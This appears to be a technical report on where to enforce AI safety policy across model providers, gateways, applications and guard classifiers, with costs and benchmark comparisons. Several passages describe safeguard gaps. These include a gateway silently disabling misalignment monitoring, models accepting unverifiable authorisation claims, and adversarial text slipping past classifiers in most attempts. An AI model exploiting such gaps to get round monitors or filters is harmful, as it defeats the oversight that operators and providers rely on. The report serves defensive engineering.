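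Account-level enforcement is risky for operators who use a gateway, because the gateway holds the provider's key and OpenAI may see all the agency's applications as one organisation. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if an organisation sends no safety identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access for all of it, whereas with identifiers it can limit the restriction to the user concerned. One persistent attacker on the website chat could therefore cut off access for the complaints tool as well. The gateway needs to pass the identifier with every request, and OpenAI notes that identifiers don't carry over between its interfaces.

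OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews a model's reasoning and actions, as well as its final text, to catch agents that may be misreading their instructions, for instance when they move sensitive data or delete something. The system can stop the conversation, but it works after the fact, so the deletion may already have happened. OpenAI therefore tells developers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval. The system covers requests through OpenAI's Responses interface but not those through Chat Completions. A gateway that translates everything into Chat Completions format would switch this safeguard off, even if nobody at the agency had decided to do so.

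### What customers can change, and how a block looks

Every large provider filters something by default, and they differ a good deal in what they let customers adjust.

Google's Gemini models have adjustable filters for categories such as dangerous content and jailbreaks. According to Google's *Safety settings*, these filters are off by default because the model's own training covers most uses. Separate protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, are always on. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists a block code for prompts that trigger these protections.

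Microsoft's Azure content filter runs by default on prompts and responses. It sorts text into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high). Every customer can move the severity threshold, but turning the filter partly or wholly off requires Microsoft's approval, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*. In 2024, Azure's jailbreak detection was optional and off by default. By 2025, Microsoft's default policies covered prompt injection and copyrighted material.

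Anthropic's newer models come with classifiers in five categories, and customers can't adjust the thresholds. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the categories as cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and general harms. Native safeguards enforce the provider's policy, and two of these five protect Anthropic's business at least as much as the public. Customers can choose which model takes over after a refusal. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that applications may use or ignore, but its account-level checks apply either way.

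The providers also report blocks in different ways:

| Provider | Block before any text | Block once the response has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A normal reply (HTTP 200) with `stop_reason: "refusal"`, often with a category | The same signal, after partial text |
| OpenAI | An error, with a code such as `cyber_policy` or `misalignment_policy_violation` | An incomplete response with the reason `content_filter`, or an error in mid-stream |
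| Google (Gemini) | `promptFeedback.blockReason` | `finishReason: SAFETY`, with safety ratings |
| Microsoft (Azure) | An error on the call | `finish_reason: content_filter` |

These signals come from filters and classifiers, but the model can also decline in its own words. OpenAI's newer interface puts such a refusal in a content part of type `refusal`. Anthropic's returns it as ordinary text, so software has to analyse the text to recognise the refusal.

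Anthropic returns refusals as normal replies, and its *Handle streaming refusals* warns that monitoring based on error rates won't show them. A refused request in a batch job is also marked as succeeded. A gateway that retries only on rate limits and server errors, like the one in Traefik's example, would pass the empty reply to the customer. The application also has to remove or rephrase the refused turn before continuing the conversation, or later messages will be refused too.

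Operators who let Anthropic retry refused requests need to check the model named in the reply, because Anthropic can send the request to another Claude model within the same call. For about an hour afterwards, later turns of that conversation may go straight to the fallback model. A gateway that logs only the model the application asked for will record the wrong model for these conversations, which are the ones a reviewer most wants to read.

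Anthropic charges for requests refused before any output in the biology, competing-models and reasoning categories, because it measures few false positives there. It doesn't charge for such refusals in the cyber and general categories, so an operator can reasonably expect more false positives in those.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same model weights. Any customer can buy Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity work, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can get direct access. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain US organisations had this access at launch.

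According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a probe screens all traffic on Fable and passes anything that looks cyber-related to a language-model classifier. The probe and classifier together decide whether to block the request. On most interfaces, flagged requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic had used the same handover for Fable 5 in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

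With safeguards off, the model built a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic published no such scores for Fable 5.1, because its classifiers fired throughout the cyber tests and left Fable performing almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The classifiers therefore make a large difference to what a security firm gets, but the travel agency would probably never notice them.

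This is the strongest case for enforcing policy at the provider. Anthropic could hardly have sold that capability to the general public by relying on each customer to run a good classifier at its own gateway, because customers who wanted the safeguard gone could remove it. Anthropic also considers its own safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to jailbreak, and its evidence comes from attacks on the deployed system.

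Anthropic says it chose a wide margin and will keep blocking some harmless work, which hurts honest users. Fable 5.1 will look for security flaws in a program's source code but not in its compiled version, the form that runs on a machine, because attackers more often lack the source. File type is only a rough guide to intent, since some defenders also have only the compiled version.

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to avoid such guesses by verifying customers. Anthropic asks applicants to its Cyber Verification Program for their identity and a description of their work, and grants individuals only a "Defense" level. OpenAI approves particular people or projects for its more permissive cyber models. Verifying who a customer is doesn't show the provider what that customer is doing at a given time.

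### What only the application knows

Take one sentence: "Write an email that gets the reader to confirm their password."

An analyst at a security laboratory and an eleven-year-old using a homework helper type the same sentence. A client has hired the laboratory to find out whether the client's staff fall for phishing, fake messages that trick people into giving up their passwords.

A classifier that reads only the text must give both the same score. Suppose the score is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5 the classifier blocks the analyst, and with 0.7 it lets the child through. No threshold gets both right, and a better classifier wouldn't either, since the two inputs are identical. The facts that separate the cases are all in the applications:

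| | Security laboratory | Children's service |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | An analyst on a staff account | A pupil, aged 11 |
| What the task is | A phishing test the client has signed for | Homework |
| What happens next | The application emails the client's staff | The text appears on the pupil's screen |
| Decision | Allow, then check the recipients | Block, and explain how to spot such emails |

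A gateway can handle this much, with a strict policy on one service's key and a lenient one on the other's.

The harder cases arise inside the laboratory. The client's contract may have ended yesterday, or the analyst may have pasted in a recipient at another company, while the key, the user and the sentence are all the same. The laboratory's application can look up the contract before it calls the model, and compare each recipient with the client's list before it sends anything. If an address isn't on the list, the application stops and asks a person. That decision doesn't depend on the text of the email, so neither the gateway's classifier nor the provider's probe could have made it.

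The application can tell the model in its system prompt that the user is an authorised tester, but an attacker can write the same thing, and the provider has no way to check. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. The application could instead send the contract's status to the gateway in a form the gateway trusts, and the gateway could then enforce the rule. The application would still decide whether the user is authorised, and the gateway would rely on that decision being right.

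The providers' own advice supports much of this. OpenAI tells developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to check every tool call against the approved scope before it runs and deny any that fall outside it. It also tells them to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval, and to stop if the reviewer is unavailable. It adds that approval for its cyber models doesn't set the scope of an engagement. Google gives the example of a video game whose makers may accept dialogue that its filter rates as dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* refers developers whose applications serve minors to separate guidance on users under 18.

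An application's design can also reduce the need for a classifier. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests letting users choose from a menu instead of typing freely, limiting the length of inputs and outputs, and answering from existing support articles where possible. The travel agency could send any question about refunds to its refunds page. The assistant would then have no reason to promise a refund, and the agency wouldn't need a classifier that understands fare rules. A gateway can't redesign the product in this way.

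Like a gateway, though, the application can't override the provider's classifier. If that classifier blocks the request to draft the email, the analyst has to apply for verification or use another model.

### The gateway side's replies

People who favour the gateway can accept most of this and still object, as Liao does, that native safeguards vary. The providers' documentation supports this objection. Google's adjustable filters are off by default and Microsoft's are on, Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model, and OpenAI's monitoring depends on the interface.

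Providers can also change a filter without telling anyone. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, an Azure customer reported in January that inputs the filter used to block as high severity were now passing with low-severity warnings, although the customer had changed no settings. This is only one complaint, and the first input listed is a harmless request, in Korean, for the latest IT news. Microsoft may have been fixing a false alarm, but the fix would still have changed the customer's policy.

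The argument against enforcing policy in each application is that separate checks come to enforce different policies. UC San Diego's *Safety and security* shows how this might start. The university offers its developers a policy-conditioned classifier, with a sample script in which the developer writes the policy and calls the classifier before the model. The sample policy forbids requests for passwords and secret keys. Each developer who copies the script will then have their own version of the policy.

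The argument about drift rests on experience with software, not on measurement. If the operator changes a rule and each team has a 90% chance of updating its own check within the month, the chance that every application is up to date by then is 73% with three applications and 35% with ten. A shared code library helps, but each team still has to install the new version, and a team that forgets the check altogether will see nothing go wrong.

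This reply is convincing for the passport rule, which is the same in every application. It is much less convincing for the laboratory's list of recipients, because that rule concerns one contract and exists in only one application, so there is no second copy for it to become inconsistent with.

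## Hosted and self-hosted classifiers

An organization that enforces a policy at the gateway still has to decide whose machines run the classifier. Buyers often ask whether "the guardrails" are self-hosted, but the answer can differ for the gateway and the classifier because different companies can run them.

Cloudflare runs both the gateway and the classifier for its customers. Its gateway sends each text to a copy of Llama Guard on Cloudflare's own machines. Amazon Web Services (AWS) began offering something similar in June 2026. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), customers of its agent platform, AgentCore, can apply Amazon's hosted safety checks to every call an agent makes through the platform's gateway, whether to a tool, a model or another agent.

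An operator can also run the gateway and use a classifier hosted by another company. According to its documentation, Bifrost, another gateway, can connect to Model Armor, a checking service from Google Cloud. The operator creates a filter template in Google Cloud, copies its ID into Bifrost, and gives Bifrost's account permission to use it.

In the reverse arrangement, the agency would rent a gateway that accepts customers' own checks and give it the web address of a classifier on the agency's server. The agency would then have to open that address to outside traffic and keep the classifier as fast and reliable as the gateway, which has to wait for the classifier's result.

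Wang and Li's OpenGuardrails suits an operator who wants to run everything. Both the guard model and its platform have an open licence, and the operator can install OpenGuardrails as a gateway or as a separate service that applications call.

The choice determines who reads a prompt that the check blocks:

| Gateway | Classifier | Outside companies that receive a blocked prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Hosted by the same company | That company |
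| Run by the operator | Hosted | The classifier's host |
| Hosted | Run by the operator | The gateway's host |
| Run by the operator | Run by the operator | None |

When a prompt passes a pre-call check, the provider receives it too, in all four rows.

### A call to ApplyGuardrail

Hosted classifiers are attractive because the provider buys the graphics processors (GPUs), keeps the models up to date and offers several kinds of check in one call. For example, ApplyGuardrail is part of Bedrock, the AWS service for renting language models, but it can check any text without calling a Bedrock model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* names OpenAI and Google Gemini as models that ApplyGuardrail can protect.

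An AWS guardrail is a stored configuration that can contain content filters (for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks), denied topics that the operator describes, lists of forbidden words, detectors for personal data, and a check that a response agrees with a source text.

AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) shows a request whose URL contains the guardrail's ID and version and whose body has two fields. The `source` field is INPUT for a user's text and OUTPUT for a model's, and `content` holds the texts.

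AWS illustrates the reply with the message "Hi, my name is Zaid. Which car brand is reliable?"

| What the guardrail does | `action` | `outputs` |
|---|---|---|
| Finds nothing to act on | `NONE` | An empty list |
| Blocks the topic "Cars" | `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` | The operator's prepared refusal |
| Masks names | `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` | The message with {NAME} in place of Zaid |

The `action` value is the same for a block and a mask, so a gateway that rejects every intervention would also reject customers' messages that only needed a name masked. To tell the two apart, the gateway has to read the reply's `assessments` field, which lists each match as BLOCKED or ANONYMIZED. In the blocking example the list contains both, because the guardrail also detected the name, so the code has to check for any BLOCKED entry first.

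The agency could write a denied topic for refund promises and run that guardrail only on responses. If the guardrail also ran on requests, it might well block customers who ask for a refund. Denied topics can be broad. In one of Amazon's own examples, a user who only asks how to invest for retirement gets a refusal under "Fiduciary Advice".

The content filters report their confidence as none, low, medium or high. The response normally omits anything that didn't match, but an operator can include it by setting `outputScope` to FULL. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes a second call, InvokeGuardrailChecks, introduced on 16 June. It returns numeric scores, needs no stored guardrail, and leaves the action to the operator. AWS's price list, *Amazon Bedrock*, shows that this call covers content filters, prompt attacks and personal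 data but not denied topics, so the refund rule would still have to go through ApplyGuardrail.

### What Microsoft and Google offer instead

The main call in Azure AI Content Safety, described in Microsoft's *Text Operations*, rates a text in the same four categories as Azure's built-in content filter. Prompt Shields, which detects jailbreaks and prompt injection, is a separate call, so a gateway that uses both has to make two calls and combine the results.

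A 2024 edition of Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists limits that would affect a small agency. Each text can have up to 10,000 characters. Microsoft trained and tested the models in eight languages, including German and Portuguese but not Dutch, and warns that quality may vary in others. To enforce its own rule, such as the refund ban, an operator uploads examples and trains a custom category. Custom categories are limited to 1,000 characters per text and five requests per second, and Microsoft says they work well only in English. Microsoft may have raised these limits since then.

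Model Armor is closer to Bedrock. One template combines filters for harmful content, prompt injection and jailbreaks, malicious links and sensitive data, and the operator sets a confidence level for each kind of harmful content. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* reports that a filter for child-abuse material is always on, and that a template can either block flagged content or only record it.

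The sample reply in Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* has separate fields for whether each filter ran and whether it found a match. A gateway that reads only the match field would treat a filter that crashed the same as one that found nothing.

### Reasons to run the classifier yourself

For most operators, self-hosting a classifier protects privacy less than it seems to, though privacy is usually the first reason people give for doing it. In the demonstration in *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j* (Eisele, 2026), a classifier on the developer's own machine checks every request, and those that pass go on to a model hosted by Mistral, so only the requests the classifier stops stay inside. A local check is enough for the agency's passport rule because it can mask the number before anything leaves. An operator who wants every prompt to stay inside has to run the answering model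 as well.

For some organisations the worry is about the law of a particular country, and they can buy a hosted check that addresses it. AWS sells Guardrails in its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate set of data centres for European customers, at about €0.26 per 1,000 text units for content filters, against $0.15 in the ordinary price list. (A text unit is up to 1,000 characters.)

The better argument for self-hosting is that the model's version stays fixed. AWS updates its guardrails automatically and advises customers to keep testing them, so the version number in an ApplyGuardrail request presumably fixes the operator's settings but not the models behind them. A self-hosted model changes only when somebody replaces it, so an auditor can rerun last March's traffic and get the same decisions. The disadvantage is that the model has not been trained on attacks invented after its release,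 and the operator has to notice when it is out of date.

Running the model also gives the operator access to its logits, the raw scores behind its output. Wang and Li argue that this doesn't help with Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, because it writes a short labelled text ("Safety: Safe", then the categories) and has only a strict and a loose mode. Their argument seems overstated, because the model still computes a logit for each possible label when it writes one, and the operator can read those logits. The operator would have to test whether they work well as a safety score.

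A classifier with public weights doesn't have to be self-hosted. Mistral released Shieldstral, a policy-conditioned classifier, in August 2026. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* says that the company offers no hosted version, but Baseten, which hosts models for others, includes it in its library, as listed in *Mistral Shieldstral 1.0 3B*. AWS also hosts gpt-oss-safeguard, an open policy-conditioned classifier from OpenAI, and charges by the token. An operator can start with a hosted copy and later move the same model to its own machines.

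### Serving a guard model

The first thing to work out is whether the model fits in the GPU's memory. A model is mostly a very long list of numbers, its parameters, and the space they take up is

memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Models usually come with 16 bits per parameter. Quantisation stores each one with fewer bits, often four, at some cost in accuracy. The formula gives these sizes for the weights of several guard models:

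| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, smallest | 0.6 billion | 1.2 GB | 0.3 GB |
| Shieldstral | 3.8 billion | 7.6 GB | 1.9 GB |
| Qwen3Guard, largest | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| OpenGuardrails | 14 billion | 28 GB | 7 GB |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 20 billion | 40 GB | 10 GB |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB |

The GPU also needs working memory for the texts it processes, which is why Mistral recommends a 16 GB card for Shieldstral, even though the model's weights need only half of that.

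Wang and Li quantised a 14-billion-parameter model with GPTQ, which rounds the weights a few at a time and adjusts the rest to compensate. They report that the quantised model runs 3.7 times faster, uses 4.2 times less memory, and keeps over 98% of the original's benchmark accuracy. In their tests, 95% of checks finished within 275 milliseconds, though this time depends on the GPU and its load.

They also describe the quantised model as having "3.3B parameters", which can't be literally true, because quantisation stores parameters in fewer bits without removing any. They probably mean that the model takes up as much memory as 3.3 billion parameters would at 16 bits, since dividing 28 GB by 4.2 gives 6.7 GB, which is roughly that size. In comparisons of guard models by parameter count, it is still a 14-billion-parameter model.

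The operator also needs a program to send texts to the model, and vLLM, which Eisele uses, is a common choice. It batches texts, meaning it runs those that arrive at about the same time through the GPU together. This greatly increases the number of checks per second, though each text may wait a little longer under heavy load. Batching especially suits a classifier that answers with one token, because the model is finished after reading the text once. gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning first, so each text occupies memory while the model produces perhaps hundreds of tokens.

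In Eisele's setup, each check sends Shieldstral a prompt with three parts: an instruction that describes the product and how tolerant to be, one yes-or-no question, and the text to judge. The program asks vLLM for one output token and the 20 most likely candidates for it, finds "yes" and "no" among them, and turns their values into a score with the same formula that OpenGuardrails uses for "safe" and "unsafe".

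Mistral recommends one question per call. If the agency wants separate scores for refund promises, medical advice and rudeness, it has to make three calls for each response. It can put all three into one instruction, but then it gets a single score and can't tell which rule the response broke.

Researchers disagree about how large a guard model needs to be. Wang and Li, whose own model is much larger, claim that models of four billion parameters or fewer struggle with ambiguous and disguised texts. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) claims that its small model matches open guard models up to seven times its size. Wang and Li's results partly support Mistral. On English prompts, the smallest Qwen3Guard averages an F1 of 82.7 out of 100 in its loose mode, and the largest, with 13 times as many parameters, averages 84.3. The gap is wider on a test of prompts in many languages, at 77.8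 against 84.9, so an agency with customers across Europe has more reason to pay for a larger model than one that only serves Britain.

(Their own model's scores in these tables need some caution. On one set of responses, OpenGuardrails scores 95.4 while every other model falls between 42 and 71. A gap like that raises the question of how closely the training data resembled the test.)

### When a GPU pays for itself

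A hosted check costs money for every text, whereas a GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle. The volume at which the two cost the same is

break-even requests per month = monthly GPU cost / (price per text unit × text units per request)

In AWS's example of a support chatbot, a customer's question has 200 characters and counts as one text unit, while the answer has 1,500 characters and counts as two. On 6 August 2026, content filters and denied topics each cost $0.15 per 1,000 text units. Running both checks on the question and answer therefore costs 3 × $0.30 / 1,000, or $0.0009.

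For the GPU, a service in which AWS runs a model that the customer supplies can stand in for a rented machine. It charged $0.05718 per minute for each unit of capacity in its US regions, and Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Llama Guard 3 8B builds on, needs two units. Over a month of 730 hours that is about $5,009. (A worked example on the same price list still uses a rate 37% higher.)

The GPU breaks even with the hosted check at $5,009 / $0.0009, or about 5.6 million exchanges a month. The chatbot in the example handles 1,000 an hour, or 730,000 a month. At that volume the hosted check costs $657 a month, and the GPU would cost nearly eight times as much.

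The answer depends heavily on the hosted product. The table below assumes four characters per token. For gpt-oss-safeguard, it also assumes separate checks on the question and the answer, a 1,500-token written policy, and 200 tokens of reasoning and verdict per check.

| Hosted check | Date of price | Cost per exchange | Break-even exchanges a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, content filters and denied topics | 6 August 2026 | $0.00090 | 5.6 million |
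| Bedrock, content filters only | 6 August 2026 | $0.00045 | 11.1 million |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B on Bedrock | 6 August 2026 | $0.00032 | 15.5 million |
| Model Armor | 29 August 2026 | $0.00004 | 118 million |

Google Cloud's *Model Armor* gives the last price, $0.10 per million tokens after two million free tokens a month. The break-even in that row probably does not exist in practice. It requires 45 exchanges a second around the clock, and if one copy of the model can't keep up, the operator has to pay for another, which raises the break-even further. If a fully loaded GPU costs more per check than the hosted service charges, self-hosting never breaks even.

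These are also low estimates because the formula leaves out wages and spare machines. An operator whose gateway stops all traffic when the classifier is down will want a second copy, which doubles both the GPU cost and the break-even volume. However, a small classifier can run on a cheaper GPU. If the agency could rent a 16 GB card for a hypothetical $400 a month, the break-even against Bedrock's two filters would fall to about 440,000 exchanges.

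The break-even point also shifts when hosted prices change. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024), the company cut the price of content filters by 80% and denied topics by 85% in December 2024, to the present $0.15. At the earlier prices and the same GPU cost, the break-even would have been about 950,000 exchanges. A company that bought GPUs in November 2024 based on that figure would have needed about six times as many exchanges to break even a month later.

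Most operators therefore save money by using a hosted classifier, and need another reason to run their own, such as privacy, a fixed model version or better detection.

### Do the hosted products detect less?

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 classifiers detect violations of rules from more than 150 real policy documents, such as platforms' community standards, guidance from financial regulators and bar associations' advice to lawyers. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help extract over 1,000 rules. They then had language models with weak safety training write texts that break each rule, and had each text rewritten into a harmless counterpart on the same subject. The resulting set has over 100,000 texts, about half of them harmful.

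The table shows F1 and recall, both out of 100, for seven of the classifiers in five domains.

| Classifier | Messaging platforms | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety (hosted) | 20.2 / 12.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.1 | 3.3 / 1.8 |
| OpenAI's newer moderation service (hosted) | 22.0 / 14.7 | 16.6 / 9.1 | 8.9 / 4.8 | 0.3 / 0.1 | 59.1 / 46.9 |
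| Bedrock Guardrails (hosted) | 39.1 / 27.9 | 64.1 / 53.0 | 46.0 / 33.1 | 44.3 / 37.4 | 80.2 / 79.7 |
| LLM Guard, using GPT-4o | 76.8 / 78.1 | 85.9 / 75.6 | 71.0 / 55.7 | 49.0 / 33.1 | 83.9 / 90.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3B (open, IBM) | 71.1 / 81.6 | 90.4 / 86.0 | 80.2 / 74.3 | 63.8 / 54.6 | 85.0 / 90.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 (open) | 62.1 / 54.8 | 58.5 / 60.6 | 56.6 / 65.8 | 39.0 / 29.0 | 83.5 / 75.9 |
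| ShieldGemma 2B (open, Google) | 4.8 / 2.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 16.5 / 24.9 | 26.8 / 40.0 |

Where a classifier runs explains little about how well it performs here. The hosted products do much worse than Granite Guardian, which an operator can run itself. But ShieldGemma is also an open model and does as badly as Azure, while LLM Guard is among the best and relies on a model that runs on OpenAI's machines.

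Taxonomy explains much more. Azure's text call covers hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The finance texts are about fraud, insider trading and money laundering, for which Azure has no category, so a recall of zero is expected. The score still matters when choosing a classifier for a bank, which needs one that catches insider trading, but it doesn't measure how well Azure recognises hate.

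Messaging platforms are a fairer test because their rules cover hate, sexual content and violence, though they also cover much that Azure ignores, such as misinformation and platform abuse. If a quarter of the violations fell within Azure's four categories, its recall of 12.7% would mean that it caught about half of what it was built to catch, which is poor but much better than the raw figure.

There is also a sign of real weakness. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), so anyone with F1 and recall can work back to precision:

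*P* = F1 × *R* / (2*R* − F1)

For Azure on messaging platforms this gives a precision of about 49%. When half the texts are harmful, a classifier that flags at random gets 50%. The result is only approximate if Kang and colleagues averaged the scores over several platforms, but it suggests that Azure flagged the harmless rewrites about as often as the harmful originals. The classifier probably reacts to the subject of a text, which the rewrites keep while removing the harm, and a missing category can't explain the result. The rewrites are much harder to classify than the harmless messages an ordinary chatbot receives, so Azure's precision on the agency's website might be quite different.

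Bedrock's results are harder to interpret. It does about as well as Llama Guard 4 on cybersecurity and finance and worse on messaging. AWS customers can also write denied topics, and if the researchers tested the standard content filters without them, a bank that described insider trading as a denied topic should do better than the table suggests. On 24 June 2025, AWS introduced a Standard tier that handles context and typing errors better and supports up to 60 languages (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*, 2025). POLY-GUARD came out the same month, so its Bedrock scores may well describe the older filters.

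The study also found that upgrading a self-hosted classifier can improve its results on some rules and make them much worse on others. On rules from Instagram, the average F1 of the Llama Guard series rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth. On rules drawn from the EU's data protection law, however, Llama Guard 2 scored 64.4 out of 100 and Llama Guard 4 scored 6.0. An operator who had upgraded without testing would have lost nearly all of that coverage. Operators who host their own models can at least keep the old version running beside the new one and compare them before switching.

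Kang and colleagues also attacked five of the best classifiers by adding misleading text to examples that all five had previously caught. The attacks got 93% of these examples past a larger Granite Guardian model, 65% past LLM Guard and 20% past WildGuard, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The test didn't include Azure, OpenAI's moderation service or Bedrock, so it doesn't show whether hosted products resist attack better than open ones. Attackers can, however, download an open model and practise on it for as long as they like.

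The more recent comparisons don't settle the matter because they leave out the hosted products. Wang and Li's tables and Mistral's launch benchmarks of August 2026 each compare a new guard model only with other open ones, so the published scores for Azure and Bedrock are more than a year old.

An operator can fill the gap for its own traffic quite cheaply. The agency could mask the personal data in 1,000 past exchanges, have someone label them by its own rules, and send them to ApplyGuardrail and a local classifier. Labelling would take a day or two, and AWS would charge 90 cents for both filters at August's prices.

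## Ways to keep one policy across providers

The travel agency doesn't want its assistant to give medical advice, except to tell customers which vaccinations a country requires. Suppose an OpenAI model answers the website chat today. The agency may move to a cheaper provider next month, and an outage may automatically switch it to another provider for an afternoon. The agency wants the rule and its exception to work the same way with every provider.

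Policy portability is the degree to which a safety policy produces the same decisions after a change to the answering model, the classifier or the interface. A setup that handles one of these changes well can fail badly on another.

### What can change under a policy

Answering models differ widely in what they refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sent the same 141 protein-design questions to 19 models, with the same system prompt. A third of the questions concerned ordinary human proteins, and the rest concerned proteins from dangerous organisms or toxins. The models' outright refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

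Two models from the same provider can also differ. The researchers wrote 15 more prompts that any careful model ought to refuse and tried each five times. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused all 75 attempts, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused 8. Customers will therefore get different treatment when an operator falls back from one to the other, even though the provider is the same.

When an operator replaces a classifier, the new one can make different decisions even if its test scores are the same. Suppose the old and new classifiers both have a recall of 85%. If they make their mistakes independently, both catch 72% of violations, both miss 2%, and they disagree about the other 26%. Real classifiers make many of the same mistakes, so the actual disagreement is probably lower, but the operator can measure it only by running both on the same texts.

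The interface changes when an application moves to a new message format, or starts to send images or use tools. agentgateway's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* explains how to use that open gateway to attach one Bedrock guardrail to models hosted anywhere. By default, the gateway checks the system prompt and ordinary message text in each request. The operator has to change a setting before it checks the content of tool calls, and only two of its guard types can read that content. By default, the guard would therefore catch a forbidden sentence in a chat message but miss the same sentence inside a tool call, even with the same policy, classifier and model.

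### One classifier in front of every provider

Most gateway vendors sell this arrangement. Cloudflare announced its version in February 2025 in *Introducing Guardrails in AI Gateway*. Redpanda, a data-streaming company, builds its version on Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and lets customers attach one guardrail to any provider. If the model runs on Bedrock, Amazon applies the guardrail as part of the model call. For calls to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Redpanda's gateway sends each prompt and response to Amazon's ApplyGuardrail API.

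Using one classifier for every provider works best for rules that the classifier already covers and that don't depend on who wrote the text, such as a ban on hate speech. The check then stays the same when the answering model changes. The drawback is that the policy depends on one classifier and its owner. A Redpanda customer who uses only OpenAI's models still needs an AWS region and Amazon credentials, because the policy is stored in AWS.

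A fixed-taxonomy classifier misapplies the agency's rule in one of two ways. Llama Guard's nearest category is Specialized Advice. If the agency blocks that category, the classifier may well stop "Ghana requires a yellow fever certificate", and if the agency ignores it, "You're pregnant, so you can skip the vaccine" gets through. Rewriting the category's description may help a little, but *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), which compares how guard models adapt, lists only one adjustment for Llama Guard that needs no retraining, which is to exempt a whole category. That fits the first version's training, which prepared it to handle categories missing from the list, a different skill from handling exceptions within a category.

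A Bedrock denied topic would probably do better, because the operator describes the topic in words and can try to include the exception.

AWS has published a complete design for such a gateway. HKU SPACE's *Safeguard generative AI applications with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a copy of the AWS post, describes a program that sends every request to ApplyGuardrail, then blocks it, masks part of it or lets it pass. Requests that pass go to whichever model the user named, on Bedrock or on Microsoft's Azure. In one example, the application's system prompt tells Claude 3 Sonnet to act as an expert financial advisor, and a user asks which single stock to buy with the proceeds of a house. The guardrail blocks the question under a denied topic called "investment_topic". It would also have blocked the question if the user had named a GPT model, so this kind of rule does carry across providers.

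This design is a weak way to keep one policy because it checks only prompts, while the agency's rule is about what the assistant says. If a customer asks an innocent question about a trip to Ghana, one model may list the entry requirements while another adds advice about pregnancy. The gateway would treat the two answers alike because it doesn't check them.

The design also leaves much of the policy to the caller. Each request has one field that sets the guardrail's strength (low, medium or high) and another that turns the guardrail on or off. AWS presents the strength levels as a benefit, since a marketing team may want looser rules than a finance team. But an application that sends "false" in the second field presumably skips the check, so a uniform policy depends on every team setting the fields the same way. An operator who copied the design could have the gateway set both fields according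 to the caller's key.

### The policy in each provider's own settings

The operator could instead implement the policy through the filters that each provider already runs. This adds no delay and uses information that a gateway lacks, such as the provider's record of an account. It is also the only approach that can loosen a provider's filter, where the provider allows that. Microsoft, for instance, lets every customer change the severity threshold of its filter.

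Translating each rule into each provider's own filter settings suits an operator with one main provider, one backup and rules that match the built-in categories. With three providers and twelve rules, the operator has to write 36 translations and recheck them whenever a provider revises a filter.

Settings with the same name may not match across providers. Azure's levels measure how severe a text is, while Bedrock's measure the classifier's confidence that the text is harmful. A mild but unmistakable insult is low in severity and high in confidence. If the operator sets both filters to "medium", Azure lets the insult through and Bedrock blocks it.

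The agency mostly can't add the vaccination rule to the providers' own filters. Azure's standard filter has no medical category, and Anthropic doesn't let customers adjust its classifiers. That leaves the system prompt, where the agency can write the full rule, including its exception, and send it to every provider.

Models differ widely in how they respond to system prompts, though. Weidener and colleagues reworded theirs in four ways and repeated part of their test on five models. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. The rewording changed how the researchers introduced the task and didn't add rules like the agency's, so this is only indirect evidence that a sentence tuned on one provider's model can have far more or far less effect on another's.

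### One written policy, read by the classifier

With a policy-conditioned classifier, the agency can write its exception in plain words and change it without retraining the classifier. *Shieldstral* (2026), the paper behind Mistral's classifier, motivates this approach with the example of a text that is fine in a cybersecurity research tool but could do harm on a mental-health platform. A classifier with fixed categories labels the text the same in both.

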